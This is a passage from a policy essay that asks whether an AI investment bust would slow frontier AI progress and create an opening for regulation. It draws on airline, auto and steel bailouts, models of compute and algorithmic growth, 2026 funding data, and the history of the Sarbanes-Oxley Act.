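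Sacks's refusal had limits too. His point about five companies applies to the failure of one developer, but not to a bust in which all five cut spending together, which by his own account would risk recession. In the same exchange he said the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier. So the White House had rejected an overt bailout while offering the kind of help that Block would call covert if the industry were in distress.

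### Relief in earlier weak periods

US airlines asked for help in two slumps and got different answers. In March 1991 a federal aviation official told Congress that direct aid would probably do more harm than good. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act in ten days. It gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover. The airlines had already been losing money, but the attacks and the grounding of flights were the main cause of the rescue. If AI follows this pattern, a rescue would depend more on a convincing national emergency than on the size of investors' losses.

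In November 2001, soon after helping the airlines, Congress transferred airport security screening from contractors hired by the airlines to a new federal agency. So a rescue doesn't have to prevent new safety rules, at least when the same event creates the demand for both.

Steel is a closer precedent for deregulation in a downturn. In 1981 Congress let steelmakers postpone compliance with parts of the Clean Air Act, which protects public health. A House committee justified the delay by saying that no other industry was suffering such economic hardship.

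The JOBS Act of April 2012 had more mixed causes. It let newly listed companies with annual revenue below $1 billion go up to five years without an outside audit of their financial controls. Congress had required these audits after the accounting scandals of the dot-com bust. Unemployment was above 8%, and supporters promised that the act would create jobs. But the recession had ended in 2009. Start-ups had complained for years about the cost of going public, and the slow recovery gave them a better argument for reducing it.

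The EU recently delayed some of its AI rules without any AI downturn. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, during the boom, because it wanted European companies to be more competitive and the technical standards weren't ready. The amended law, which took effect in July 2026, moved duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The separate duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. A bust could give European companies a stronger case for further delay.

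### When aid gives a government control

Governments can demand something in return for aid. Two weeks after Friar's remarks, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, asked what the public should expect if it supported the industry (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). For frontier AI, a government could make aid depend on tests before each release, an outside auditor and prompt reports of dangerous incidents.

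The Chrysler rescue shows how strict the conditions on government aid can be. In 1979 Congress guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of the company's debt, on condition that its banks, workers, suppliers and others contribute at least $1.43 billion. Chrysler also lobbied for exemptions from environmental deadlines and was refused, though the whole industry later got some relief. Chrysler repaid the loans early, and the government made $311 million on rights to buy its shares.

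In 2008 and 2009 the US government rescued General Motors (GM) and Chrysler and tightened regulation of car makers at the same time. The two companies needed public loans to survive in the winter of 2008, and the Bush administration required them to limit executives' pay and submit recovery plans. The Obama administration rejected the plans in March 2009, made GM's chief executive resign and put both companies through bankruptcy. Chrysler's new partner, Fiat, could earn part of its stake by building a car in the United States that travelled 40 miles on a gallon of fuel. That May, GM and Chrysler joined other car makers in accepting stricter national fuel-economy standards. Aid wasn't the only reason, since Ford and Toyota accepted the standards without a bailout and all the companies wanted to avoid separate state rules.

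It also became GM's majority owner, with about 61% of the shares. A share offering in November 2010 cut its stake to about a third, and it sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it eventually linked to 124 deaths. Federal safety officials had considered a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. The first decision came before the bailout. The second came while the government was a large shareholder, which created an apparent conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that ownership influenced the decision. The case is therefore weak evidence that ownership makes regulators lenient, though it is a reason to keep the regulator separate from the shareholder.

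A small stake gives a government less direct financial reason to avoid rules than critics suggest, because corporate tax already gives it a larger interest in the company's profits. Suppose the government owns 5% of a profitable developer and a safety rule reduces the company's after-tax value by 10%. The government's stake falls by an amount equal to 0.5% of the company's original value. If the developer pays the full 21% corporate tax, the same fall in profits costs the Treasury about 2.7% of that value in future tax, more than five times as much.

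The political reason is probably stronger, since everyone can see a share price. The Intel stake had reached $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and President Trump regularly boasts about the gain. A president who does that would be embarrassed if his own regulator made the shares fall sharply. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* reports that in July 2026 Altman discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies do the same through a public fund. The fund would spread AI's profits more widely, but it would also tie a popular public asset to the share prices of every company a frontier law would cover.

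Ownership doesn't guarantee control either. Intel described the government's holding as passive, with no seat on the board and no right to information. The government does have a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions. A similar share in a frontier developer could let officials block a dangerous release, but a president could also use it to reward friends or punish critics. The way the government got its Intel stake makes this a realistic worry. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers in which Intel's finance chief was warned that "rejection will have consequences".

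Conditions on rescue money work best when a company has no other source of funds and the government sets them before it pays. GM was in that position in 2008, and some neoclouds could be during a bust, but Google probably wouldn't be. A government that relied on conditions alone might end up supervising the weakest companies while the richest developers trained the most capable models without any new duties. It could still do some good by requiring a rescued cloud company to check who rents its machines.

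Covert relief is more dangerous for frontier rules because it may consist of removing them, and it benefits rich companies as well as weak ones. It often comes without conditions, but Congress can attach them. The 1981 steel act gave companies extra time only if they invested the money they saved in modernising their plants. Congress could likewise offer faster permits only to data-centre operators whose frontier customers accept independent safety tests.

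## Whether a bust would slow AI progress, and by how much

A funding cut would take a while to affect AI models, so the extra time that supporters of the policy-window argument expect from a bust would not come immediately. Some companies would run short of cash within months, but chips, buildings and supply contracts from the boom would keep adding computing power for a year or more.

### From money to models

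Developers with large reserves could keep operating for some time without new investors. Anthropic received about $104.8 billion after fees from its November share offering and a private placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It had spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Not counting sales revenue, which reached $17 billion in the third quarter, the new money would pay for nearly six years of computing at the first-half rate, or about one year if the cost kept quadrupling annually. A loss of outside funding would therefore threaten Anthropic's growth long before it threatened the company's existing work.

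Neoclouds have much less financial slack than large technology companies. CoreWeave owed $72 billion and operated 51 data centres when its bonds crashed in the autumn, and investors put its chance of default above 60%, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Borrowing costs for Meta and Alphabet had risen only modestly.

Data centres and chips respond more slowly, because installed chips keep working after share prices fall. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports an October 2026 estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the world's stock of AI computing power would equal about 13 months of current sales. If sales then suddenly halved and stayed at that level, the stock would still grow by about 46% in the next year, compared with 150% on trend, assuming nobody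 retired old chips.

Contracts also keep production going. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that by late October 2026 Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. Of this, $203 billion falls in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* notes that such commitments run over several years and aren't money already spent, so Nvidia could try to renegotiate them. But it would have a strong reason to take the parts and sell the chips, at lower prices if necessary.

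Cloud companies had also taken on $500 billion of data-centre lease obligations by December 2025, as Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025) reported. Some of these leases let the customer cancel if the building is late, and many buildings are late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*.

A developer in trouble could protect its largest training runs by cutting experiments, but not for long. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in a robustness check that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's research computing and experiments take the rest. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If total research computing stopped growing, training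 that grew at that pace from a tenth of the total would take half of it after one year and all of it after about 17 months.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow last. Researchers would keep what they have learned, although layoffs and cancelled experiments would delay new discoveries. Models already in training would also reach the market during the first months of a bust, so the public might see rapid progress just as investment collapsed.

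### A worked example

If training compute grows by a factor of *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor of *a*, effective compute grows by a factor of *c* × *a*, and a thousandfold gain takes ln(1000) / ln(*c* × *a*) years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of *a*, which range from about 3 to 4. The table also includes a faster rate of 6.

| Growth in training compute | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 6x a year |
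|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 2x a year | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A complete halt in the growth of training compute delays the thousandfold gain by 3.7 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and by 1.8 years at the faster rate. During such a halt, developers keep training models of the same size, so even in the bottom row the industry still spends a great deal of money.

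Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5x a year, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Some higher figures measure catch-up, meaning how little compute a follower needs to match a capability that another developer already has. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant thought such estimates were too high but 3x was too low. Fast catch-up would limit the effect of a bust, because poorer companies could still reach today's frontier capabilities.

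The top row's baseline is also generous, because training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5 times a year. Training would eventually need every chip. If training compute grew 2.5 times a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, the thousandfold gain would take 3.4 years even without a bust. A halt would then add 2.9 years.

A bust would probably be temporary. If training compute stopped growing and then resumed growing at 5x a year, with algorithms improving 3x a year throughout, the delay to AI progress would be about 60% of the length of the halt. A halt of two and a half years, roughly as long as the Nasdaq's fall after March 2000, would delay progress by about a year and a half. The delay could be shorter if investors spent more afterwards to catch up.

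### If better algorithms need more computing power

Every figure so far assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much computing power researchers have. Whitfill and colleagues assume almost the opposite. They call the algorithmic multiplier *A* and the computing power used for experiments *E*, and assume that *A* improves according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles within months at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of algorithms.

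If algorithms improve 3x a year while computing power grows 5x, λ/β is about 0.68. If growth in computing power then slows to 2x a year, algorithms improve only 1.6x a year, and the thousandfold gain in the example takes 5.9 years instead of 3.9. If computing power stops growing, algorithms still improve, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β at 0.5, the thousandfold gain would take about 56 years.

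A half-century halt is hardly realistic, but the range from 6.3 to 56 years shows how much the estimate depends on one assumption. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which human researchers contribute to algorithms. In that version, halving the growth of computing power slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%, provided that OpenAI's staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. By the same calculation, a complete halt in the growth of computing power would slow progress by about 90%. A company in a bust would probably stop hiring as well, which would bring the result closer to the simpler model's.

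They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the system completes half the time. They checked their model against two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which larger versions use more computing power but the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose almost in a straight line with computing power over about four orders of magnitude.

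But this test covers only how computing power affects capability. The algorithms in each family were fixed, so it can't show whether researchers with fewer chips would find fewer good ideas. The historical record can't easily settle this either, because computing power and algorithms improved together from 2019 to 2025, so a long bust would be the first good test.

### Estimates of the delay

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own forecasts of its computing costs, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability would be seven years. Later milestones would be delayed longer because developers would make less of the necessary progress before the slowdown began.

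Both dates now look too late. The forecast assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If systems reach month-long tasks before 2028, a slowdown that starts in 2028 won't delay that milestone, though a bust that starts in 2027 still could.

Todd estimated that a halving of AI share prices would cause a delay of a couple of years, shorter than the four and seven years that Whitfill and colleagues found. He gave two reasons to expect a delay: start-ups without revenue might fail because venture capitalists stopped funding them, and the crash might show that investors expected slower adoption of AI. The crash would cause only the first of these delays. Slower adoption would be coming anyway, so campaigners can't count it as time gained. To delay progress by two years in the worked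 example, training compute would have to stop growing for 3.4 years if algorithms didn't depend on it, or about two years if they depended on it as strongly as Whitfill and colleagues assume. Either halt would be a severe bust, much worse than a fall in share prices.

In 2025, Leicht expected hardly any delay. He thought companies had "mostly committed" the funding for the next few years of construction, and that the computing power needed for AGI was arguably on its way already. Developers would have less access to chips and might lose some staff, but many researchers cared more about the mission than the pay. Events since then support him more on chips than on buildings. Nvidia's supply commitments more than tripled between the spring and autumn of 2026. Yet the regulatory data company RegLayer counted at least 47 large US data-centre projects blocked by authorities, delayed or withdrawn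 that year, and analysts at Bernstein judged only about 35% of the planned pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects a slowdown even without a crash. In a debate, he pointed out that the largest training run cost perhaps $5 million in 2020 and that costs had since risen roughly 300-fold in five years. Another such rise would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thought technology companies couldn't afford. If AI hasn't transformed the economy by then, he expects progress to taper off, and AGI could take much longer. On this view, a bust in 2027 would bring forward a slowdown due within a few years anyway, so it would delay AI progress by less than a comparison with today's growth suggests.

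Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors unsure of their returns will want to see results from one project before paying for the next. A correction would make investors more cautious still. If they waited longer between commitments, computing power could grow more slowly even if no one cancelled a project.

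### Could a bust speed AI up?

Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed. Many went bankrupt after 2001, new owners bought their networks cheaply, and cheap bandwidth helped the next generation of internet companies. A glut of AI chips could help the surviving developers in the same way, as Nesov told Remmelt.

Chips left over from a bust would be less useful than cable, however. Amazon told investors in the summer of 2026 that servers and network equipment pay off in about three years, while data-centre buildings last more than thirty, according to *Οι hyperscalers επιβεβαιώνουν το AI story* (2026), a commentary in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. A building with a power connection would be closer to unused fibre, but a new owner would have to fill it with new chips. Lower prices also don't add computing power, so developers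 could train larger models on cheap chips only if other customers gave those chips up. A glut would therefore help most if demand for AI products collapsed. There was no glut in late 2026, when Microsoft was still waiting for capacity it had ordered.

AI systems also do part of the research now. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made these ratings. If AI can replace scarce researchers, a developer that laid off staff could lose less progress than it would have in 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) expects substantial automation once time horizons reach tens of hours. It also expects limits on computing power to slow progress only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in algorithms.

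The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen and say their model stops working if it does. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, examines the objection that progress needs experiments, which need chips, and finds it unconvincing. If he is right, a bust would do little to slow such an explosion once it had begun.

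The systems of December 2026 give less reason to expect that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that AI couldn't yet build its successors independently but might be able to in the near future, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). AI systems that do research also use the same chips as their experiments, so a developer short of computing power would have to choose between running more of these systems and running the experiments they propose.

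### Spending and funding while shares fell

By early December 2026 the fall in share prices had raised financing costs for some companies but had not produced a bust. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. JM Financial, in the November note reported by NDTV Profit, projected that the four largest cloud companies would spend $935 billion in 2027, 28% more than in 2026. Bank of America thought hyperscalers might spend as much as $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They would have to borrow or raise the difference, so these plans are exposed to the credit market in a way earlier ones weren't.

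Microsoft and Alphabet spent less than analysts expected in the September quarter. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, including leases, after forecasting $50 billion. It blamed outside suppliers for delivering computing capacity late, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. About 75% of the money went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. Microsoft gets computing power sooner this way, but it could also cut spending faster than if it had committed the money to long construction projects. Alphabet's finance chief still expected a large increase in spending in 2027.

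Even JM Financial's projection implies some slowdown. A *Financial Times* count put the four companies' 2025 spending at $410 billion, so their spending rose by almost 80% in 2026, while the computing power of new chips grew 2.5 times a year. If computing power per dollar kept improving at the same pace, the projected 28% rise in spending would mean growth of about 1.8 times. The calculation is crude because chips are only part of capital spending and other companies buy them too. But the worked example's baseline already looked generous compared with growth of 2.5 times a year, and the ordinary forecast for 2027 implies slower growth than that.

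OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value*, though *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the original valuation at $1.5 trillion. By 6 November it had closed on $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and it hoped to raise as much as $20 billion in total. Even $20 billion would be far less than the $122 billion it raised in March, although the valuation was almost 50% higher than it was then.

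According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, potential buyers of Anthropic's shares valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq fell on 5 November. Two weeks later, Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price that implied a value of $1.5 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) called this a sign of strong demand despite talk of a bubble. But some of that demand came from Anthropic's own suppliers. Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of the shares, about a quarter of what Anthropic received. Under Ramzanali's ban on circular equity financing, Anthropic might have had to raise much of that money elsewhere.

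The companies in real difficulty were further down the supply chain. The data-centre developer SB Energy and the cloud company Firmus delayed or shelved their share offerings. According to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030. If larger companies bought the neoclouds' data centres, frontier developers would lose little computing power.

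Meanwhile, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, only days after the largest share offering on record. It wanted at least six more weeks to strengthen security and alignment, a reason unrelated to money. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help develop a more advanced one. Six weeks is a short delay, but the fall in shares had not caused a comparable one at Anthropic by then.

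### How much delay would a law need?

More ambitious laws take longer. California's frontier act took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force. New York's will have taken almost two years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before the duties on general-purpose models applied and more than five before the Commission could fine those models' providers. Congress passed Dodd-Frank almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and agencies then had to write the detailed rules.

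Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away if training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Suppose also that a bust stops compute growth on the day a legislator introduces the bill. The table shows how long the halt would have to last for the law to take effect before the capability arrives.

| Time until the law takes effect | Delay needed | Halt needed if algorithms don't depend on computing power | Halt needed if they depend on it fully |
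|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | None | None |
| 3 years | 1 year | 1.7 years | About 1 year |
| 5 years | 3 years | Even a permanent halt gives only 2.9 years | About 3 years |

A slowdown could also delay the capability long enough for the three-year law. If training compute grew 2x a year instead of 5x, and algorithms still improved 3x, the capability would arrive after about three years, at roughly the same time as the law. Given the spending forecasts for 2027, compute growth could conceivably fall to near 2x a year without a bust. But a bust that began late, or that mainly bankrupted neoclouds, would give legislators less time than shown in the table. And no delay would allow a law to take effect before risks that already exist, such as help with cyberattacks.

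Legislators can also gain time by writing a law that takes effect sooner. In this example, a bill that takes two years instead of three saves as much time as a 1.7-year halt in the growth of training compute. Congress could perhaps save that year by copying text from the state laws.

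## What was regulated after the dot-com crash

Congress can legislate quickly after a financial scandal. The main law to come out of the dot-com crash, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, changed how listed companies check and report their accounts. The president signed it in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy trader Enron went bankrupt. Congress passed no comparable law on the internet, even though internet shares had led the crash and a federal agency had already asked for a law on online privacy.

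### From the Nasdaq's peak to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Nasdaq Composite fell from a closing high of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to a closing low of 1,114 on 9 October 2002. For the first 20 months of the decline, Congress showed little interest in new rules for companies. In November 2001, Enron, the seventh-largest US company by revenue, admitted that it had overstated its profits for years. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

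*The Crisis in Corporate Governance* (Hamilton, 2003) explains that Enron placed debts in separate entities that it left out of its accounts, while counting the revenue from the same deals. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, questioned some of these practices but went along with them. Andersen earned $27 million from consulting for Enron in 2000, more than it earned from the audit.

The Republican-controlled House passed a fairly mild accounting bill on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. Democrats controlled the Senate, and Paul Sarbanes, chair of its Banking Committee, wanted a stricter law and eventually got one. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, reports that he needed until the end of May to satisfy his own party's members, and several more weeks to win over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant.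 Even then, the majority leader hoped for a vote only after the August recess, and opponents thought the pressure for reform created by Enron's collapse had faded.

On 25 June the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed that it had wrongly booked $3.8 billion of expenses as investment. The Senate took up Sarbanes's bill on 8 July and passed it 97 to 0 a week later. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July. Four days later, the House approved the final version 423 to 3 and the Senate approved it 99 to 0. President Bush signed it on 30 July.

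The act did several things:

- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, set their standards and discipline them. Auditors had largely supervised themselves until then.
- It barred auditors from selling nine other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit.
- It required the directors who oversee the audit to be independent of management.
- It made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly signing false ones.
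- Under its section 404, companies had to assess their internal financial controls, and an outside auditor had to check the assessment.
- It banned most company loans to executives, lengthened prison terms for fraud, gave defrauded investors more time to sue and protected employees who reported fraud.

### Falling prices, fraud and the election

Falling share prices, corporate scandals and the midterm elections of November 2002 all put pressure on Congress at once, but the order of events helps separate their effects. Technology shares had been falling for almost two years when Enron failed, and Congress had passed no major law in response. The crash of October 1987, which included the largest one-day fall in US market history up to then, led to no major law either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to use that crash to gain authority over financial derivatives and failed.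 As Romano points out, the 1987 crash didn't coincide with revelations of corporate misconduct.

Polls also suggest that fraud mattered more than falling share prices. Before the scandals, the share of Americans who told Gallup they had a lot of confidence in big business fell only from 29% in June 2000 to 28% a year later, while the S&P 500 fell by about 16%. Over the next year, the index fell by about 19%, but confidence dropped to 20% by June 2002, after Enron. Prices probably had some effect, since Romano finds that confidence in business and the S&P 500 tended to move together between 1990 and 2003.

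Falling prices did add urgency in the final weeks. During the Senate debate in the second week of July, several senators cited the latest drop in share prices as a reason to pass the bill. The S&P 500 kept falling until 23 July, when it was down more than a third from a year earlier. Falling prices may also have helped expose the frauds. In *Bubble Laws*, Ribstein (2003) argues that a boom makes fraud easier and that investors discover it when their gains disappear. If he is right, a crash can lead to a law indirectly, by revealing misconduct sooner.

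The election best explains why Republicans gave in. They feared that Democrats would call them soft on corporate crime, and business gave them little support for resisting, because the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, supported the Senate bill while the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. But the election alone can't explain the timing. Everybody already knew its date in early June, when the bill seemed stuck, and the new event after that was WorldCom's disclosure.

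### Old proposals and the window for new ones

Much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had been proposed before the scandals. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, tried in 2000 to stop auditors from selling consulting to their clients. He lost because members of both parties backed the accountants. Less than two years later, Senate Democrats relied on him and his former chief accountant for advice, and much of what he had wanted became law. Romano uses Kingdon's model to explain that this happened because Levitt had a finished proposal when the policy window opened.

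Some advocates used the Enron scandal to pass rules that had little to do with the company's failure. A campaign finance bill that had stalled before the scandal passed in March 2002, though nobody claimed that Enron's political donations had caused its collapse. This precedent is encouraging for people who hope a financial scandal could help pass a frontier AI law. However, the bill was already well known and Enron had been a prominent donor, so the bill's supporters could easily explain the connection.

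The Senate debate on accounting is less encouraging. At one point 36 Republicans each wanted to offer an amendment and Democrats had 58 more, some on subjects as distant as the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. The Senate then voted to limit debate, which under its rules excluded any amendment that wasn't closely related to the bill. A senator who tried to add safety tests for AI models to a bill on data-centre debt could lose the amendment in the same way. Getting the tests into the committee's draft or winning both parties' consent would be safer. The Senate added the ban on executive loans by consent, without debate, after Bush had criticised such loans in a speech.

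### Rules on the internet

While Congress tightened the rules on accounting, federal policy on the internet mostly stayed loose or became looser.

| Date | Event | Nasdaq's fall from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2000 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks Congress for an online privacy law | About a third |
| 21 December 2000 | Clinton signs a law freeing most privately traded derivatives from oversight | More than half |
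| 4 October 2001 | The FTC's new chairman says a general privacy law would be premature | About two-thirds |
| 14 March 2002 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chooses light regulation for cable broadband | Nearly two-thirds |
| May 2002 | A Senate committee approves the Online Personal Privacy Act, but no floor vote follows | About two-thirds |
| 30 July 2002 | Bush signs the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Nearly three-quarters |

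In an FTC survey of commercial websites, only 20% of a random sample even partly followed all four practices the agency considered basic: telling visitors what data the site collected, giving them a choice about how it was used, letting them see it and keeping it secure. The commissioners then voted 3 to 2 to ask for a law because the majority thought self-regulation had not done enough.

Bush then appointed Timothy Muris to chair the FTC. In October 2001 Muris said it was too soon to know how to write a workable law, and pointed to the confusing notices that banks had sent their customers under a 1999 financial privacy law. He promised to spend more on enforcing existing law instead. Senator Ernest Hollings tried again in April 2002 with the Online Personal Privacy Act. His bill would have required websites to get consent before collecting sensitive data, such as health records, and to let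 people opt out of the use of other data. It would also have overridden state laws. The Commerce Committee, which Hollings chaired, approved the bill in May, but it went no further.

The FCC ruled in March 2002 that cable broadband was an "information service". This exempted it from the duties of telephone companies, such as serving all customers on fair terms. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2005, and that August the FCC did the same for broadband over telephone lines, which had carried such duties. The FCC argued that light regulation would encourage investment. Its new Republican majority favoured this approach anyway, but the failure of so many telecoms companies made the argument more persuasive. The bust may therefore have helped deregulation here.

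The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 exempted over-the-counter derivatives from most regulation. These are private contracts, made outside an exchange, whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The law was partly a product of the boom, since a group of senior officials had recommended the exemption in November 1999. Erik Gerding's *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* (2013) argues that booms put policymakers under pressure to repeal rules, grant exemptions and enforce the law less strictly. Congress acted on that pressure nine months after the market had turned. The law also exempted the kind of electronic energy trading that Enron ran. Congress left that exemption in place until 2008, so the Enron scandal, which produced Sarbanes-Oxley, led to fewer rules on the company's main business than on its accounts.

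Some internet regulation still passed after the crash. Hackers broke into California's state payroll database in 2002, and that September the state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when hackers had taken their personal data. In 2003 California also required commercial websites to post privacy policies, and Congress passed a law on junk email that overrode stricter state rules. People could see the harm from hackers and junk email regardless of how internet shares were doing.

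### The attacks of September 2001

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 may also explain why online privacy law failed. They turned attention to security, and within seven weeks Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government wider surveillance powers. Muris announced his change of policy three weeks after the attacks.

But by the time of the September 11 attacks, Congress had had almost 16 months to act on the FTC's request, and the derivatives law had passed nine months earlier. The change of administration probably matters more for the FTC's and FCC's decisions, because Bush chose both chairmen. Terrorism also didn't keep other business off the agenda for long. Hamilton suspected that the administration's attention to terrorism and Iraq was partly meant to distract people from domestic problems. If so, it had limited success, since 71% of Americans in a September 2002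 poll still thought the government should do more about corporate fraud.

The privacy and accounting bills both came from Democratic committee chairmen in the same Senate, faced opposition from business, and left their committees about a month apart. The September 11 attacks, the fall in share prices and the coming election affected both, but the WorldCom scandal helped only the accounting bill. This suggests that a bill needs a scandal on its own subject, and that general distrust of business isn't enough. Two bills can't prove this, particularly as the FTC's chairman opposed the privacy bill while the president came to support the accounting one.

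### Are laws made after crashes any good?

Before the dot-com crash, the legal historian Stuart Banner looked at 300 years of English and American history in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* and concluded that new technology had not caused new rules on trading shares. Investors adopted the telegraph and the telephone early, yet no burst of regulation followed either. Crashes were a much better predictor. Banner lists six periods of falling prices in eighteenth-century England, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after five of them. New York passed the first significant American securities law after a crash in 1792, and Congress passed the federal securities acts of the 1930s after the crash of 1929.

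Banner's explanation is that many people always distrust speculators, but while prices rise, too many others oppose restrictions because they are making money. When prices fall, that opposition weakens. He admits exceptions in both directions, and many of his English examples are proposals that Parliament considered but did not enact. His evidence also shows only that crashes lead to rules on trading in shares, not that they lead to rules on whatever technology the investors had bought.

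Critics of Sarbanes-Oxley accept much of this history and conclude that legislators should distrust their own reactions. Ribstein popularised the term "bubble laws" for such legislation. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes the law professor John Coffee, who summarises the critics' view as a belief that Congress shouldn't legislate after a crash because it will overregulate crudely. Ribstein went further and questioned whether the act had any benefits at all, according to *Larry Ribstein on the Holes in SOX* (Cone, 2006). In a book with Henry Butler, quoted in *Happy 10th Birthday Sarbanes-Oxley* (Verret, 2012), he argued that the direct costs were "only the tip of the iceberg", partly because lawyers could use minor reporting mistakes as grounds to sue.

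Romano's more specific criticism covers four parts of the act: independent audit committees, the limits on auditors' other services, the ban on loans to executives, and executives' certification of accounts. She found that most of the available research gave no reason to expect the first two to help investors. Many of the banned loans had helped executives buy their companies' shares, which shareholders usually want them to do. The research on certification was mixed. She argues that Congress ignored the studies because it was acting in a crisis and the accountants and companies that might have cited them had lost their influence.

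Romano also thought the costs fell most heavily on small companies. In one survey, companies with revenue under $25 million expected to pay outsiders an average of $222,200 to meet the rules on internal controls, compared with $2.9 million at companies with revenue over $5 billion. As a share of those revenue thresholds, the expected cost was about 15 times as large for the small companies. Romano warns that only ten small companies answered the survey and that some of the costs may have been temporary.

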